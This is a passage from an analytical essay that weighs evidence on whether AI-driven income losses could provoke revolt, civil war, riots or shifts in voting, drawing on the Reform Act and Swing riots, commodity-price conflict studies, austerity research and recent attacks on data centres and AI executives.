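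Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share. The average constituency had 9.4 riots nearby, which implies a rise of about 4.4 points. The reformers' overall share rose by 13.7 points, from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, so on this estimate the riots account for about a third of the increase. Aidt and Franck estimate about half, by comparing constituencies with many riots to those with few. Riots did not predict how the same constituencies had voted in 1830, before the unrest spread, which makes it less likely that riots were simply more common in places that already favoured reform.

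To better isolate cause and effect, Aidt and Franck also used an instrumental variable, the walking time from Sevenoaks, the village where the riots began. The riots spread along the roads, so constituencies further away had fewer of them for reasons that should have had little to do with politics. This gave a much larger effect, about 2.5 points per riot. Multiplied by the average number of riots, that comes to almost 24 points, far more than the whole increase. The estimate could be right only if the reformers would have lost a great deal of support without the riots.

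Saiegh (2024) re-examines the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and attributes the gap between the two estimates to a faulty assumption that each riot had the same effect everywhere. Saiegh concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill, or that fear of revolution drove the vote for the Whigs. The smaller estimate is more believable, but it does not explain why voters changed their minds. Someone who saw a neighbour's barn burn might have feared a revolution or decided that the old government could not keep order.

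The election was also only one of several obstacles the bill had to overcome, and the Whig leaders had favoured reform before the riots. In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck (2019) studied the earlier one-vote victory and found that peaceful campaigning and broad public support played an important role. Some members of Parliament also backed the bill because their counties would gain seats.

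The Act did not give the labourers the vote. It raised the electorate from about 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mostly by adding property owners and better-off tenants. This doesn't fit the simple model, in which the elite gives power to the people who threaten it. Aidt and Franck suggest that the aim was to satisfy middle-class dissidents who might otherwise have led the labourers. If a government responded to unrest over AI in the same way, it might make concessions to displaced lawyers and programmers and offer little to warehouse workers.

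Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75% higher odds of voting reform in neighbouring countries. If the chance of reform in a given year was 2%, it would rise to about 3.4%. Revolutions abroad may have frightened governments, but they also spread democratic ideas, and we can't separate the two effects using this figure alone.

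### Losing the power to bargain

These models assume that the poor will always be able to threaten the rich from time to time. Some writers on AI argue that the poor could lose that power permanently. Governments and employers have had to make concessions to ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service. Britain, for example, gave the vote to almost all adult men in 1918, after conscripting millions of them.

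In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) say people keep institutions working in their interest deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and also without trying, because businesses and states need them. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, so a government that let its workers starve would soon have little to tax. They argue that a state funded mainly by AI profits would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Past regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on the people they were failing. Kulveit and colleagues think an automated state might not depend on its people in this way, and so might survive failing them.

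They describe a mild and a severe version of this outcome. In the mild version, people live well on dividends or public payments but gradually lose their say over what the economy produces. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until even necessities become unaffordable.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future with countries that live off oil, where rulers can neglect schools and businesses because their money comes out of the ground. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace workers from the bottom of each company upwards, first through a freeze on junior hiring and then through layoffs, perhaps during a recession. The hiring freeze resembles the Stanford findings on young workers. If Drago and Laine are right about the order, people would also lose their leverage one group at a time. After the juniors had gone, senior staff could still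 threaten to walk out, but they would have less reason to.

The same argument applies to force. Soldiers may refuse to shoot at crowds that include their relatives. A government that could rely on autonomous weapons instead would need the loyalty of far fewer people, although those few could become more dangerous to it.

This argument predicts that grievance would grow while fewer revolts succeeded. Suppose that a group of countries has ten serious attempts at revolution in a decade, and four succeed. If AI doubled the number of attempts but cut the success rate to 10%, there would be twenty attempts and two successes. People might also stop trying. If the rich received 80% of income and a revolution would destroy 90% of all income, the poor would have 20 out of every 100 now and 10 after a revolution, even if they took everything left. They would be worse off than in any row of the table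 but would still have no reason to revolt, so the absence of revolt would be poor evidence that they were content.

### Reasons to doubt the argument

Pensioners are an obvious counterexample. They do little paid work and no military service, but democracies spend heavily on them, in large part because they vote. Defenders of the argument can reply that the state still needs taxes from workers, who expect to retire themselves. No country's experience yet shows whether voting rights would survive if the state needed hardly anyone's work.

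The comparison with oil also gives mixed results. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Kuwait's ruling family has kept most of the power but gives citizens government jobs and generous benefits. These cases suggest that the institutions a country has before the money arrives matter a lot, and that rulers who do not need their citizens' labour may still pay to keep them quiet. Kuwait is closer to the mild version in *Gradual Disempowerment* than to the severe one.

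Elites also compete with each other. Acemoglu lists theories in which they extend the vote for their own reasons, such as to reduce costly patronage or to encourage investment in workers' skills. Competition could still lead elites to extend the vote after AI disruption, since a faction losing a power struggle might want millions of voters on its side. The skills motive would weaken if employers no longer needed skilled workers.

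*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) identifies a group of experts who expect people to remain in the economy as owners of capital and consumers, even if machines do nearly all the work. People who own capital would then keep some influence. But the poorer half of American households hold only about 1% of the country's shares, so most of them would depend on others deciding to share the profits.

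Jedlička criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. Unrest could cause such an interruption if voters or strikers forced governments to slow automation.

Ordinary people would have a strong reason to act early. In the second row of the table, the poor would gain 5 a year from revolution. If everyone knew that this was the last year in which revolution was possible, the rich would have to offer a single payment worth as much as 5 a year for ever. At the same 5% discount rate, that is 100, the whole of national income. Conceding the vote might not be enough either, because rulers who no longer feared revolution could later cancel elections. The bargaining models therefore suggest that revolt could be most likely while AI is still spreading, before it has made ordinary people dispensable. But people would have to foresee losing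 the power to revolt and agree on roughly when it would happen.

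## Whether falling incomes cause civil war

If people weigh their wages against what they could win by fighting, lower wages should make civil war more likely. Economists have tested this for more than twenty years, mostly with data on farmers in poor countries, because weather and world prices change farmers' incomes for reasons that have little to do with local politics. They still disagree, partly because they process the same data in different ways.

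### Rain and conflict in Africa

Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti (2004), in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, used rainfall as an instrumental variable for economic growth in 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. The median country irrigated only 1% of its cropland, so a dry year meant a poor harvest. When rainfall rose by 10% from one year to the next, growth was about half a percentage point higher. They studied whether a country had a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a given year, which happened in 27% of cases.

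A five-percentage-point drop in economic growth raised the chance of conflict in the following year by over 12 percentage points, an increase of nearly half over the usual chance. The chance of a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in the year rose by a similar proportion. Surprisingly, the effect was no smaller in the richer or more democratic African countries.

The 12-point estimate is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 2 to 24 points. Rain also explained little of the variation in growth, which makes this kind of estimate unreliable. When Miguel and colleagues compared growth and conflict without using rain, they found almost no relationship. They suspect that errors in African income statistics hide it.

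A comment with the same title, Ciccone's *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2011), raised a more basic problem with the original study, which measured changes in rainfall from one year to the next. If a region that normally gets 100 cm of rain has a wet year with 130 cm and then returns to 100, rainfall has fallen by 23% without a drought. Ciccone found that conflict was more common two years after high rainfall, and was not significantly more common after low rainfall. Data extended to 2009 showed no robust link between rainfall and conflict.

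Miguel and Satyanath (2011), in *Re-examining Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, replied that their result also holds with rainfall levels, and that rain had less effect on growth after 2000. If the second point is right, the newer data show only that rain has become a poor way to study the effect of incomes. But the 2004 paper reported that estimates using rainfall levels were not always statistically significant. The rainfall evidence is suggestive, but I wouldn't put much weight on the size of the estimated effect.

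### Coffee and oil in Colombia

Changes in world prices can also cause income shocks. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), Dube and Vargas studied Colombia, where guerrillas, paramilitaries and the army had been fighting for decades. When coffee prices fell sharply in the late 1990s, violence rose more in municipalities that grew a lot of coffee. They attribute this to lower wages, which made it easier for armed groups to recruit. When oil prices rose, violence increased in the oil region, because local governments had more revenue for armed groups to steal.

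Dube and Vargas counted attacks, clashes and casualties in each Colombian municipality and checked whether these followed world coffee and oil prices more closely where people produced more of either. Colombia is a large coffee exporter, so its own troubles could affect the world coffee price. To avoid this problem, they used only the price movements that came from other countries' exports. Bazzi (2014) describes this method in *Commodity Price Shocks and Conflict*, a lecture that reviews research on the subject.

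This is stronger evidence than a comparison between countries, because every municipality had the same national government and army. It also supports both halves of the economists' theory, that violence rises when people have less income to give up by fighting and when there is more wealth to seize. However, Colombia was already at war, so the results cannot show whether a slump would start a war in a peaceful country. Armed groups might also have moved fighters into the coffee districts from elsewhere, which would have raised violence there relative to other districts even if the national total had stayed the same.

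A study of Africa suggests that this distinction matters. Berman and Couttenier's *External Shocks, Internal Shots* divided sub-Saharan Africa into squares about 55 km wide and found that local violence generally fell when foreign demand for a place's products rose. Bazzi points out that the effect was concentrated near ports and borders, where people depend more on trade, and was weaker for countries as a whole.

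### No effect on new wars

Bazzi and Blattman (2014) reported the most prominent negative result in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*. They collected prices for 65 commodities and the exports of 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. They also separated the start of a conflict from its continuation, which many earlier studies had combined. In the rainfall study, for example, about 200 of the 743 country-years had a conflict, but only 38 conflicts began during the period.

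Bazzi and Blattman found that export price shocks had no effect on whether new conflicts started, even when the shocks were large and the country was at high risk. They looked separately at poor, unequal and ethnically polarised countries, and at sub-Saharan Africa. Higher prices did raise national income and household spending, so the lack of effect is unlikely to be because export prices don't matter economically. They also found weak evidence that rising prices made existing wars shorter and less deadly.

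To learn more about the causes, they split the commodities into three groups. Annual crops such as grain need many workers and are hard to tax, so they should mainly affect wages. Oil and metals need few workers and are easy to tax, so they should mainly affect the prize. Perennial crops such as cocoa fall in between. None of the groups had a clear effect on new conflict. Bazzi concludes in a lecture that the evidence is least favourable to the prize theory, but adds that failing to find an effect does not prove there isn't one.

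### Pooling the natural experiments

Blair and colleagues tried to settle the question by combining all the credible studies. Among 3,346 search results, they found 376 quantitative studies of commodity prices and armed conflict. They kept the 46 natural experiments that compared places over time as world prices changed. They could convert the results of 37 of these to a common scale, which gave 88 estimates.

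The average effect of higher prices on conflict across all commodities was almost zero (−0.001) because opposing effects cancelled out. Higher prices for farm goods reduced conflict (−0.021), while higher oil and gas prices increased it (0.010). Higher prices for minerals that people can dig up by hand, such as gold and some diamonds, also increased it slightly (0.004).

The estimate of −0.021 is in standard deviations, a measure of typical variation, so an unusually large price rise reduces conflict by about 2% of its typical variation. Even an effect this small can matter, because prices can move a long way and attacks are rare. In an earlier draft, Blair and colleagues applied the estimate to Peru and Colombia, where coffee prices rose by 190% between 1993 and 1998. It implied 55% fewer attacks in coffee-growing areas.

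The farm result depends on how one averages the studies. The figure of −0.021 comes from a fixed-effects model, which gives the most weight to the most precise studies and estimates the average effect in the places they covered. A random-effects model assumes that the true effect differs from place to place, and estimates what to expect in a new one. Under this model, the farm estimate shrinks to −0.009 and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.165). The same coffee boom would then imply only about 24% fewer attacks. The oil estimate is 0.010 under both models.

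For predictions about AI, the random-effects estimate is more relevant because AI would be a new setting. Results also vary widely between the farm studies. If the model estimates this variation correctly, higher farm prices would *increase* conflict in about four settings out of ten. Some of this variation makes sense. In the Philippines, for example, higher banana prices increased conflict only where the fruit was grown on large plantations, which use more capital and fewer workers than small farms.

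### Fixed and changing weights

Blair and colleagues' study pooled every kind of armed conflict, from small clashes to full civil wars. Researchers disagreed about whether farm prices affect the outbreak of civil wars until *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) re-examined Bazzi and Blattman's data on the same 118 countries. When agricultural prices rose by one standard deviation over three years, the risk of a civil war starting fell by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, or about 30%, which implies a drop from roughly 1.8% a year to 1.3%.

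The two studies reach opposite conclusions largely because they calculate each country's export prices differently. A country that exports coffee and cotton needs one index for both, so researchers average the two prices and weight each by its share of exports. With fixed weights, the price shock in year t is

shock = Σ wᵢ (log pᵢ,ₜ − log pᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where pᵢ is the world price of commodity i and wᵢ is its share of the country's commodity exports. If no price changes, the shock is zero. Bazzi and Blattman's weights change every year, and one can split the resulting shock into two parts:

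shock = Σ wᵢ,ₜ (log pᵢ,ₜ − log pᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + Σ (wᵢ,ₜ − wᵢ,ₜ₋₁) log pᵢ,ₜ₋₁

The first part measures changes in prices. The second measures changes in what the country exports, and it can be large even when every price stays the same.

Suppose the price of coffee has doubled since the base year and the price of cotton hasn't changed. Neither price changes this year, but coffee's weight drops from 60% to 50% because farmers in a troubled region have stopped harvesting it. The index with changing weights falls by almost 7%, as though world prices had dropped.

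This matters because unrest can cause the change in exports. Bazzi and Blattman tried to avoid this by using exports from two to four years earlier. But a country may be in turmoil for years before a war officially begins, so older export figures can reflect the same troubles. They also had to interpolate across gaps of up to five years in many countries' figures, and where the earliest records were missing they used the first available weights. Ciccone (2020), in *International Commodity Prices and Civil War Outbreak*, argues that these estimated changes add further errors to the index.

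The table uses Ciccone's estimates for all 118 countries from 1957 to 2007. It shows how a 20% rise in farm prices over three years would change the risk that a civil war starts in a given year.

| How the price index is built | Change in risk (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Changing weights | −0.02 | −0.30 to +0.27 |
| Main farm export only | −0.18 | −0.50 to +0.14 |
| Fixed weights from 1980 | −0.49 | −0.92 to −0.06 |
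| Fixed weights, average of all years | −0.57 | −1.10 to −0.03 |

Ciccone is right that fixed weights are better for isolating the effect of prices, but a country's exports in 1980 may be a poor guide to what it sold in 1960 or 2005. More importantly, the ranges in the table overlap a lot, and those for fixed weights only just exclude zero, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to close to a full percentage point.

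Bazzi and Blattman had also tried fixed weights from 1980 and reported the same conclusion. One reason may be that their main index combined farm goods with oil and metals. When Ciccone combines them for the full period, the estimate with 1980 weights falls by about half and is barely significant even by a lenient standard. The effect is stronger in sub-Saharan Africa after 1980, where a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices over three years cut the risk of a civil war starting by about 60%. On balance, higher farm prices probably make civil wars less likely to start, at least in Africa.

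### Rises and falls in income

In *Internal conflicts and shocks*, Laville and Mandon (2025) found that shocks that raise farm incomes are associated with less conflict, but shocks that reduce them had no effect on average. They examined rises and falls separately, using 2,464 estimates of local effects from 64 studies, and corrected for publication bias. Ciccone's statistical model instead assumes that a price fall does as much harm as an equal rise does good.

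The correction matters because researchers are less likely to publish results that contradict the expected mechanism. In a later summary, Laville and Mandon note that nearly 70% of studies look at harmful shocks, and that journals favour findings that conflict rises when incomes fall. Bazzi and Blattman, in a 2011 draft of *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, suspected that errors and publication bias distorted the field. Blair and colleagues found no sign of such bias in studies of commodity prices, but Laville and Mandon's collection also includes climate shocks. Laville and Mandon also found that shocks raising income from mining and other extraction had no average effect, which makes the prize theory look weaker than it does in Blair and colleagues' results for oil.

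Income losses can still cause conflict when their average effect is zero, because opposing effects can cancel out. A drought may make recruits cheaper but also leave less to steal, and aid may arrive before people become desperate. A price change that makes one group poorer usually makes another better off. McGuirk and Burke (2017), in *The Economic Origins of Conflict in Africa*, found partly offsetting effects. In areas that grow food, higher food prices reduced fighting over territory but increased fighting over the harvest. IGC's *Food fights*, a summary of this research, adds that the same price rise increased large-scale conflict in cities, where people buy their food.

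### How far the results apply to AI

For people who sell office work, AI that did the work cheaply would resemble a fall in the price of coffee for coffee growers. But most of the studies concern places where civil war was already fairly common. The countries in Blair and colleagues' sample are on average 40% as wealthy as the world as a whole, and Ciccone's sample excludes rich countries. Mandon warns against applying such results to countries outside the areas studied.

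Even if AI raised the risk of civil war by the same proportion everywhere, it would add far more risk in poor countries than in rich ones. A 30% increase, for example, would raise Fearon and Laitin's estimates of the ten-year risk from 1% to 1.3% for a rich country and from 18% to about 23% for a poor one.

Income losses from AI would also last longer than those from a bad harvest. The studies mostly measure price changes over one to three years, and many prices later recover. In a model by the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2009), a temporary loss is more dangerous than a permanent one. A bad harvest makes fighting more attractive because it lowers the wages a rebel gives up now but not the wealth he hopes to control for years afterwards. A permanent decline lowers both, so fighting becomes no more attractive than before.

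AI might not fit either case, because it could lower wages permanently while raising total output. The invented figures below compare one year's wage with the long-term value of winning.

| Situation | Wage given up | Value of winning | Value of winning per unit of wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| One bad harvest | 70 | 1,000 | 14 |
| Permanent decline | 70 | 700 | 10 |
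| AI lowers wages and raises output | 70 | 1,200 | 17 |

On this logic, AI would be worse than a bad harvest because it would act like a coffee slump and an oil boom at the same time. But that depends on rebels being able to capture the gains from AI, which would be difficult in most poor countries because the data centres would be abroad.

When coffee prices fall, workers' incomes and government revenue usually fall together, so the price studies have trouble separating the effect of poorer workers from that of a weaker state. Miguel and colleagues say that their results fit both explanations. If wars start mainly because workers are poor, AI could be dangerous even in a growing economy. But AI could reduce the danger if wars start mainly because the government can no longer pay its soldiers, provided the government could tax the extra output. None of these studies covers a country where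 wages fell for years while public revenue rose, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger.

Mexico is a closer parallel to a lasting loss of income. Bazzi describes research by Oeindrila Dube and colleagues on the period after the North American Free Trade Agreement, which exposed Mexican farmers to American competition. Maize prices fell by 59% between 1990 and 2005. In areas suited to growing maize, rural wages fell, the authorities seized more locally grown marijuana and opium poppy, and drug cartels killed more people. The losses led to more organised crime, but not to a rebellion against the government. Displaced office workers might turn to online fraud, which suits their skills better than growing drug crops or fighting a guerrilla war.

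### Poor countries that sell office work

The studies apply most directly to poorer countries that could lose foreign customers to AI. Berman and Couttenier's African study included financial crises in the countries that bought a place's exports. A wave of foreign companies replacing their call centres with software would be similar, because demand would also fall due to events abroad.

The Philippines has one of the largest outsourcing industries in the world, with about 1.8 million workers and revenue equal to roughly 8% of GDP. It also has a long-running communist insurgency. If the industry lost half its revenue over three years and nothing replaced it, growth would be about 1.3 percentage points lower in each of those years. That would be a serious slump, but much smaller than the five-point drop in the African example.

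The workers are also unlikely to join the insurgency, because call centres are mostly in Manila and other cities, while the guerrillas operate in remote rural areas. The indirect effects could be more important. Many workers send money to relatives in the provinces, who might have to look for other income if the payments stopped. The industry also earns dollars, so losing it could weaken the currency and make imported rice more expensive. If the African findings on food prices apply, that would increase the risk of conflict in cities. Each of these steps is plausible, but nobody has tested the whole sequence.

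The countries with the highest risk of civil war have less exported office work to lose. Pakistan has several active insurgencies, but its exports of information technology services are only about 1% of GDP. South Sudan and the Central African Republic sell almost no office work abroad. They would lose more if AI reduced demand for their commodities or reduced the aid they receive, and they could do little to cushion the loss. Hill, Khadan and Selcuk (2025) report in *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* that about 70% of fragile and conflict-affected economies are in debt distress or at high risk of it, up from around 40% a decade ago, and that jobs there are growing more slowly than the population.

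Researchers could study such losses much as Dube and Vargas studied coffee. They would record how much each district depends on outsourcing before AI takes over the work, then test whether violence rises more in the dependent districts as foreign orders fall. They would have to fix each district's measure of dependence in advance to avoid the problem with Bazzi and Blattman's weights. They should count fraud and gang killings as well as insurgent attacks, because the Mexican case suggests that a study limited to rebellion could miss most of the violence.

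## Whether machines, job losses and budget cuts lead to riots or to votes

Most of the countries where AI is spreading fastest are unlikely to have a civil war, but people there could plausibly riot or vote in anger. The best evidence that machines can provoke riots comes from rural England in 1830, where labourers couldn't vote. Most of the evidence on voting comes from the last few decades, in countries where nearly everyone could vote.

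### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers used to thresh grain by hand, beating it with flails to separate it from the husks. They did this in winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. These machines spread faster after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. Labourers destroyed hundreds of them in the Swing riots of 1830.

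Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They counted threshing machines mentioned in advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, mostly for farms for sale or rent, and added those listed in official farm surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, 26.1% of those with a machine had a riot between 1830 and 1832, compared with 13.6% of those without. Each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots, which is more than the average of 0.31 riots per parish.

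That comparison could overstate or understate the effect. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Most machines were also never advertised in the newspapers. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in an advertisement.

To get around these problems, Caprettini and Voth used soil as an instrumental variable. The early machines paid for themselves only on wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on clay had about half as many machines as parishes with no clay, and about half as many riots. The clay parishes had a similar share of farm workers and no less unrest before 1830, so the soil plausibly affected the riots mainly through the machines.

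This method gives 6.4 to 6.6 riots per machine, about 17 times the ordinary estimate. Machines missing from the newspapers explain much of the gap. If the newspapers recorded only one machine in nine, each recorded machine stands for nine real ones. But the larger estimate implies more riots than occurred. At 6.5 riots each, the roughly 600 recorded machines in the parishes would account for 3,900 riots, and there were only about 3,000. The margin of error is wide enough to include smaller effects that would give a believable total. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

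Machines also explain the location of the riots better than their timing. The machines had already been spreading for twenty years when the riots broke out in 1830. That year there was also bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

The effect depended on whether labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, probably because people could leave for other work. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method does not work well in smaller samples. If the results are right, AI would be most likely to cause unrest where it removed people's other ways to make a living along with their original jobs.

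The Swing riots did not become a revolution. The army put them down, and courts sentenced 252 people to death, of whom 19 were hanged and most were transported to Australia instead. The labourers gained little from the Reform Act of 1832, but *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) cites research which found that their attacks noticeably delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties.

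### Budget cuts

People who can vote still protest, especially when governments cut spending. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* (2020) used *New York Times* reports to count riots, anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people, general strikes, political assassinations and attempts to overthrow the government in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. The average country had about 1.5 incidents a year, and the highest annual total was 38, in Italy in 1947.

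Unrest rose with the size of the cut:

| Change in government spending | Average incidents per country per year |
|---|---|
| Increase | Just under 1.4 |
| Small cut | No higher than with an increase |
| Cut of more than 3% of GDP | 2.7 |
| Cut of 5% of GDP or more | About 4 |

Most of the additional incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, and few were assassinations or attempted coups. The pattern also held when Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and, for the years after 1970, unemployment.

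Recessions had a weaker effect. For a country of 10 million people whose economy shrinks by 2%, the model predicts 0.11 incidents a year if the government cuts spending by 1% of GDP and 0.72 if it cuts by 10%. If the economy shrinks by 10% and the cut stays at 1%, the prediction is only 0.27. The gap is smaller in the underlying estimates, where each percentage point of growth lost in an ordinary downturn adds about 0.04 incidents and each point of spending cuts adds 0.065. Even so, a government's response to a recession seems to matter at least as much as the recession itself.

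Hard times can cause both unrest and budget cuts, so Ponticelli and Voth also used cuts in neighbouring countries to predict cuts at home. Governments tend to copy their neighbours, and a neighbour's past decisions should have little direct effect on domestic protest. With this method, they estimated that a cut of 2.5% of GDP added 1.7 incidents per 10 million people, about ten times the ordinary estimate of 0.16. As with the soil estimate for the Swing riots, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because neighbouring countries often share economic troubles as well as policies.

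Spending cuts were linked to unrest in full democracies but had almost no measurable effect on it in the other countries. This may be because dictatorships ban or crush protests, or because foreign reporters hear less about protests there. But the data included only 267 country-years for the other countries, compared with 904 for the full democracies, and the margin of error for the smaller group is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one in full democracies. The link in full democracies still counts against the idea that people who can vote have no need to protest.

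Timing may help explain why budget cuts so reliably provoke protests. In France in 1995, most protests against Prime Minister Alain Juppé's austerity plan came within weeks of its announcement to parliament, before most people could have felt its effects. When a government announces cuts, everyone they threaten hears about them at the same time and knows who is responsible. Job losses from AI have so far come mostly from employers not advertising jobs they would otherwise have filled, so people have had no similar announcement to protest against.

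### If AI erodes taxes on wages

AI could lead to budget cuts by shrinking the wages that governments tax. In the earlier example, a government that taxed wages at 30% and profits at 20% lost revenue equal to 1% of national income when AI shifted 10% of national income from wages to profits. Ponticelli and Voth found no increase in unrest after cuts of that size, and the government could also borrow. But if the profits went to foreign companies that paid no tax in the country, revenue would fall by 3% of national income, close to the level at which unrest began to rise. The risk of unrest therefore depends more on whether the government can tax those who gain from AI than on how many jobs AI replaces.

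Ponticelli and Voth found that higher government revenue, usually from higher taxes, had no significant effect on unrest. This suggests that a government short of money would be safer raising taxes than cutting services. However, a fuel tax set off France's yellow vest protests in 2018, ten years after the study's data end. A tax on AI profits would fall on far fewer people than a fuel tax, though they could resist it by lobbying or by moving the profits elsewhere.

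Their measure of cuts would be a poor warning sign in an AI boom, because it divides spending by GDP. If the economy grew by 10% and a government that had been spending 40% of GDP kept its budget the same, the ratio would fall to about 36%. This would count as a severe cut although nobody had lost a service. The measure could also miss a real loss. If the number of people on unemployment benefit doubled and the benefits budget rose by 20%, spending would be higher but each person would receive 40% less. That could cause as much anger as an ordinary cut.

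### Imports, robots and financial crises

Rich democracies have already lost many industrial jobs to foreign competition and automation, and the political effects researchers have measured are mostly in how people vote. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), the economists David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi studied the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after 2000 by comparing areas whose industries competed directly with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not. To separate the effect of China's growth from that of American conditions, they used Chinese exports to other rich countries as an instrument.

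Areas that faced more competition from Chinese imports shifted towards Republican presidential candidates. In congressional elections, the same competition made mostly white areas more likely to elect conservative Republicans and districts where minorities were the majority more likely to elect liberal Democrats. In a separate note, the four economists calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, which would have given her the presidency.

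Robots seem to have had similar effects. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig estimated how vulnerable individual western Europeans were to automation. They used each person's age, sex and education to predict the job they would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with the pace of robot adoption. Using people's current jobs would have been misleading, because robots might already have pushed them out of earlier ones. People more vulnerable to automation were more likely to support the radical right and, to a much smaller extent, the radical left.

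Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would also have gone to Clinton if robot use had stopped growing in the years before 2016. This claim and the one about imports could both be true, because Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, and any factor that moved a small fraction of voters could have changed the result. Neither finding means that most Trump voters were responding to lost jobs.

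Financial crises have increased both far-right voting and unrest. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average, for example from 10% to 13%. Ordinary recessions had no such effect. Anti-government demonstrations nearly tripled after financial crises, riots doubled and general strikes increased by about a third.

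The reason financial crises differ from other recessions is unclear, but people may blame bankers and politicians for them and resent paying to rescue the banks. If so, a collapse in AI investment that required a public bailout could cause more political instability than the gradual loss of the same number of jobs to AI.

The studies of imports and robots measured votes but not riots, so they cannot show that voting replaced violence. Neither shock is likely to have caused unrest on the scale of 1830, because thousands of riots in Ohio or northern England would have been hard to miss. But smaller protests may have increased without anyone connecting them to imports or robots.

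### Attacks and protests against AI

By December 2026, most opposition to AI in the United States had been peaceful and local, and much of it concerned data centres. According to *Beyond Misuse*, the research project Data Center Watch counted $98 billion worth of projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes later disputes in which local officials were threatened and residents were arrested at public meetings. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a document showing that police search social media for posts against data centres (*Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*).

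AI companies have also faced protests. In August 2026, 13 students occupied the Washington office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for two hours (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026).

Two attacks in April 2026 were far more serious. On 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, a 20-year-old from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reported finding a list of AI executives' and investors' addresses, along with writings warning that AI would probably lead to human extinction.

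The apparent motives were a local building project in one case and fear of extinction in the other, so neither attack is evidence that people who lose their jobs to AI turn to violence. Threats are even less reliable evidence. In December, South Korean police raided the home of a man who had threatened to blow up the headquarters of Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. According to AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), he had made the threat to Claude, apparently as a joke after its answers annoyed him.

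Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, argues that AI could nevertheless create conditions in which more people turn to violence. The theory covers lost work and concentrated wealth, governments that misuse AI or fail to control it, and damage to people's identities and relationships. All of these can involve what Veilleux-Lepage calls an accountability gap, in which AI contributes to a serious harm but no particular person seems to have decided on it. For example, a company may automate a department without any executive choosing which workers should suffer.

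This gap may not make violence less likely. People usually need someone to blame before they act together, but Veilleux-Lepage expects the blame to move to whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a data centre or the councillor who approved it. If executives hire bodyguards, attackers may choose easier targets. The shooting in Indianapolis fits this argument, but one case cannot establish a pattern.

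Hundreds of millions of people have reasons to resent AI, but only a handful have allegedly attacked anyone over it. Veilleux-Lepage answers this objection by arguing that grievances are necessary for such violence but not sufficient, and does not claim to predict how much there will be. That is a reasonable defence, but it means the theory gives little indication of whether ten times as many job losses would lead to ten times as many attacks or hardly any more.

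Public sympathy could also encourage violence, because an attacker who expects to become a folk hero has one more reason to act. In a poll taken a week after the fatal shooting of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called the killing at least somewhat acceptable. Very few people who say this would help a killer.

### Fear of losing work

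Dislike of AI is common, especially among the young. In a March 2026 NBC poll cited in *Beyond Misuse*, the share of people with a positive view of AI minus the share with a negative view was −44 points among those aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. Veilleux-Lepage thinks this gap reflects how exposed each group is to losing work. It may, but young people and older men also disagree about many things unrelated to their jobs.

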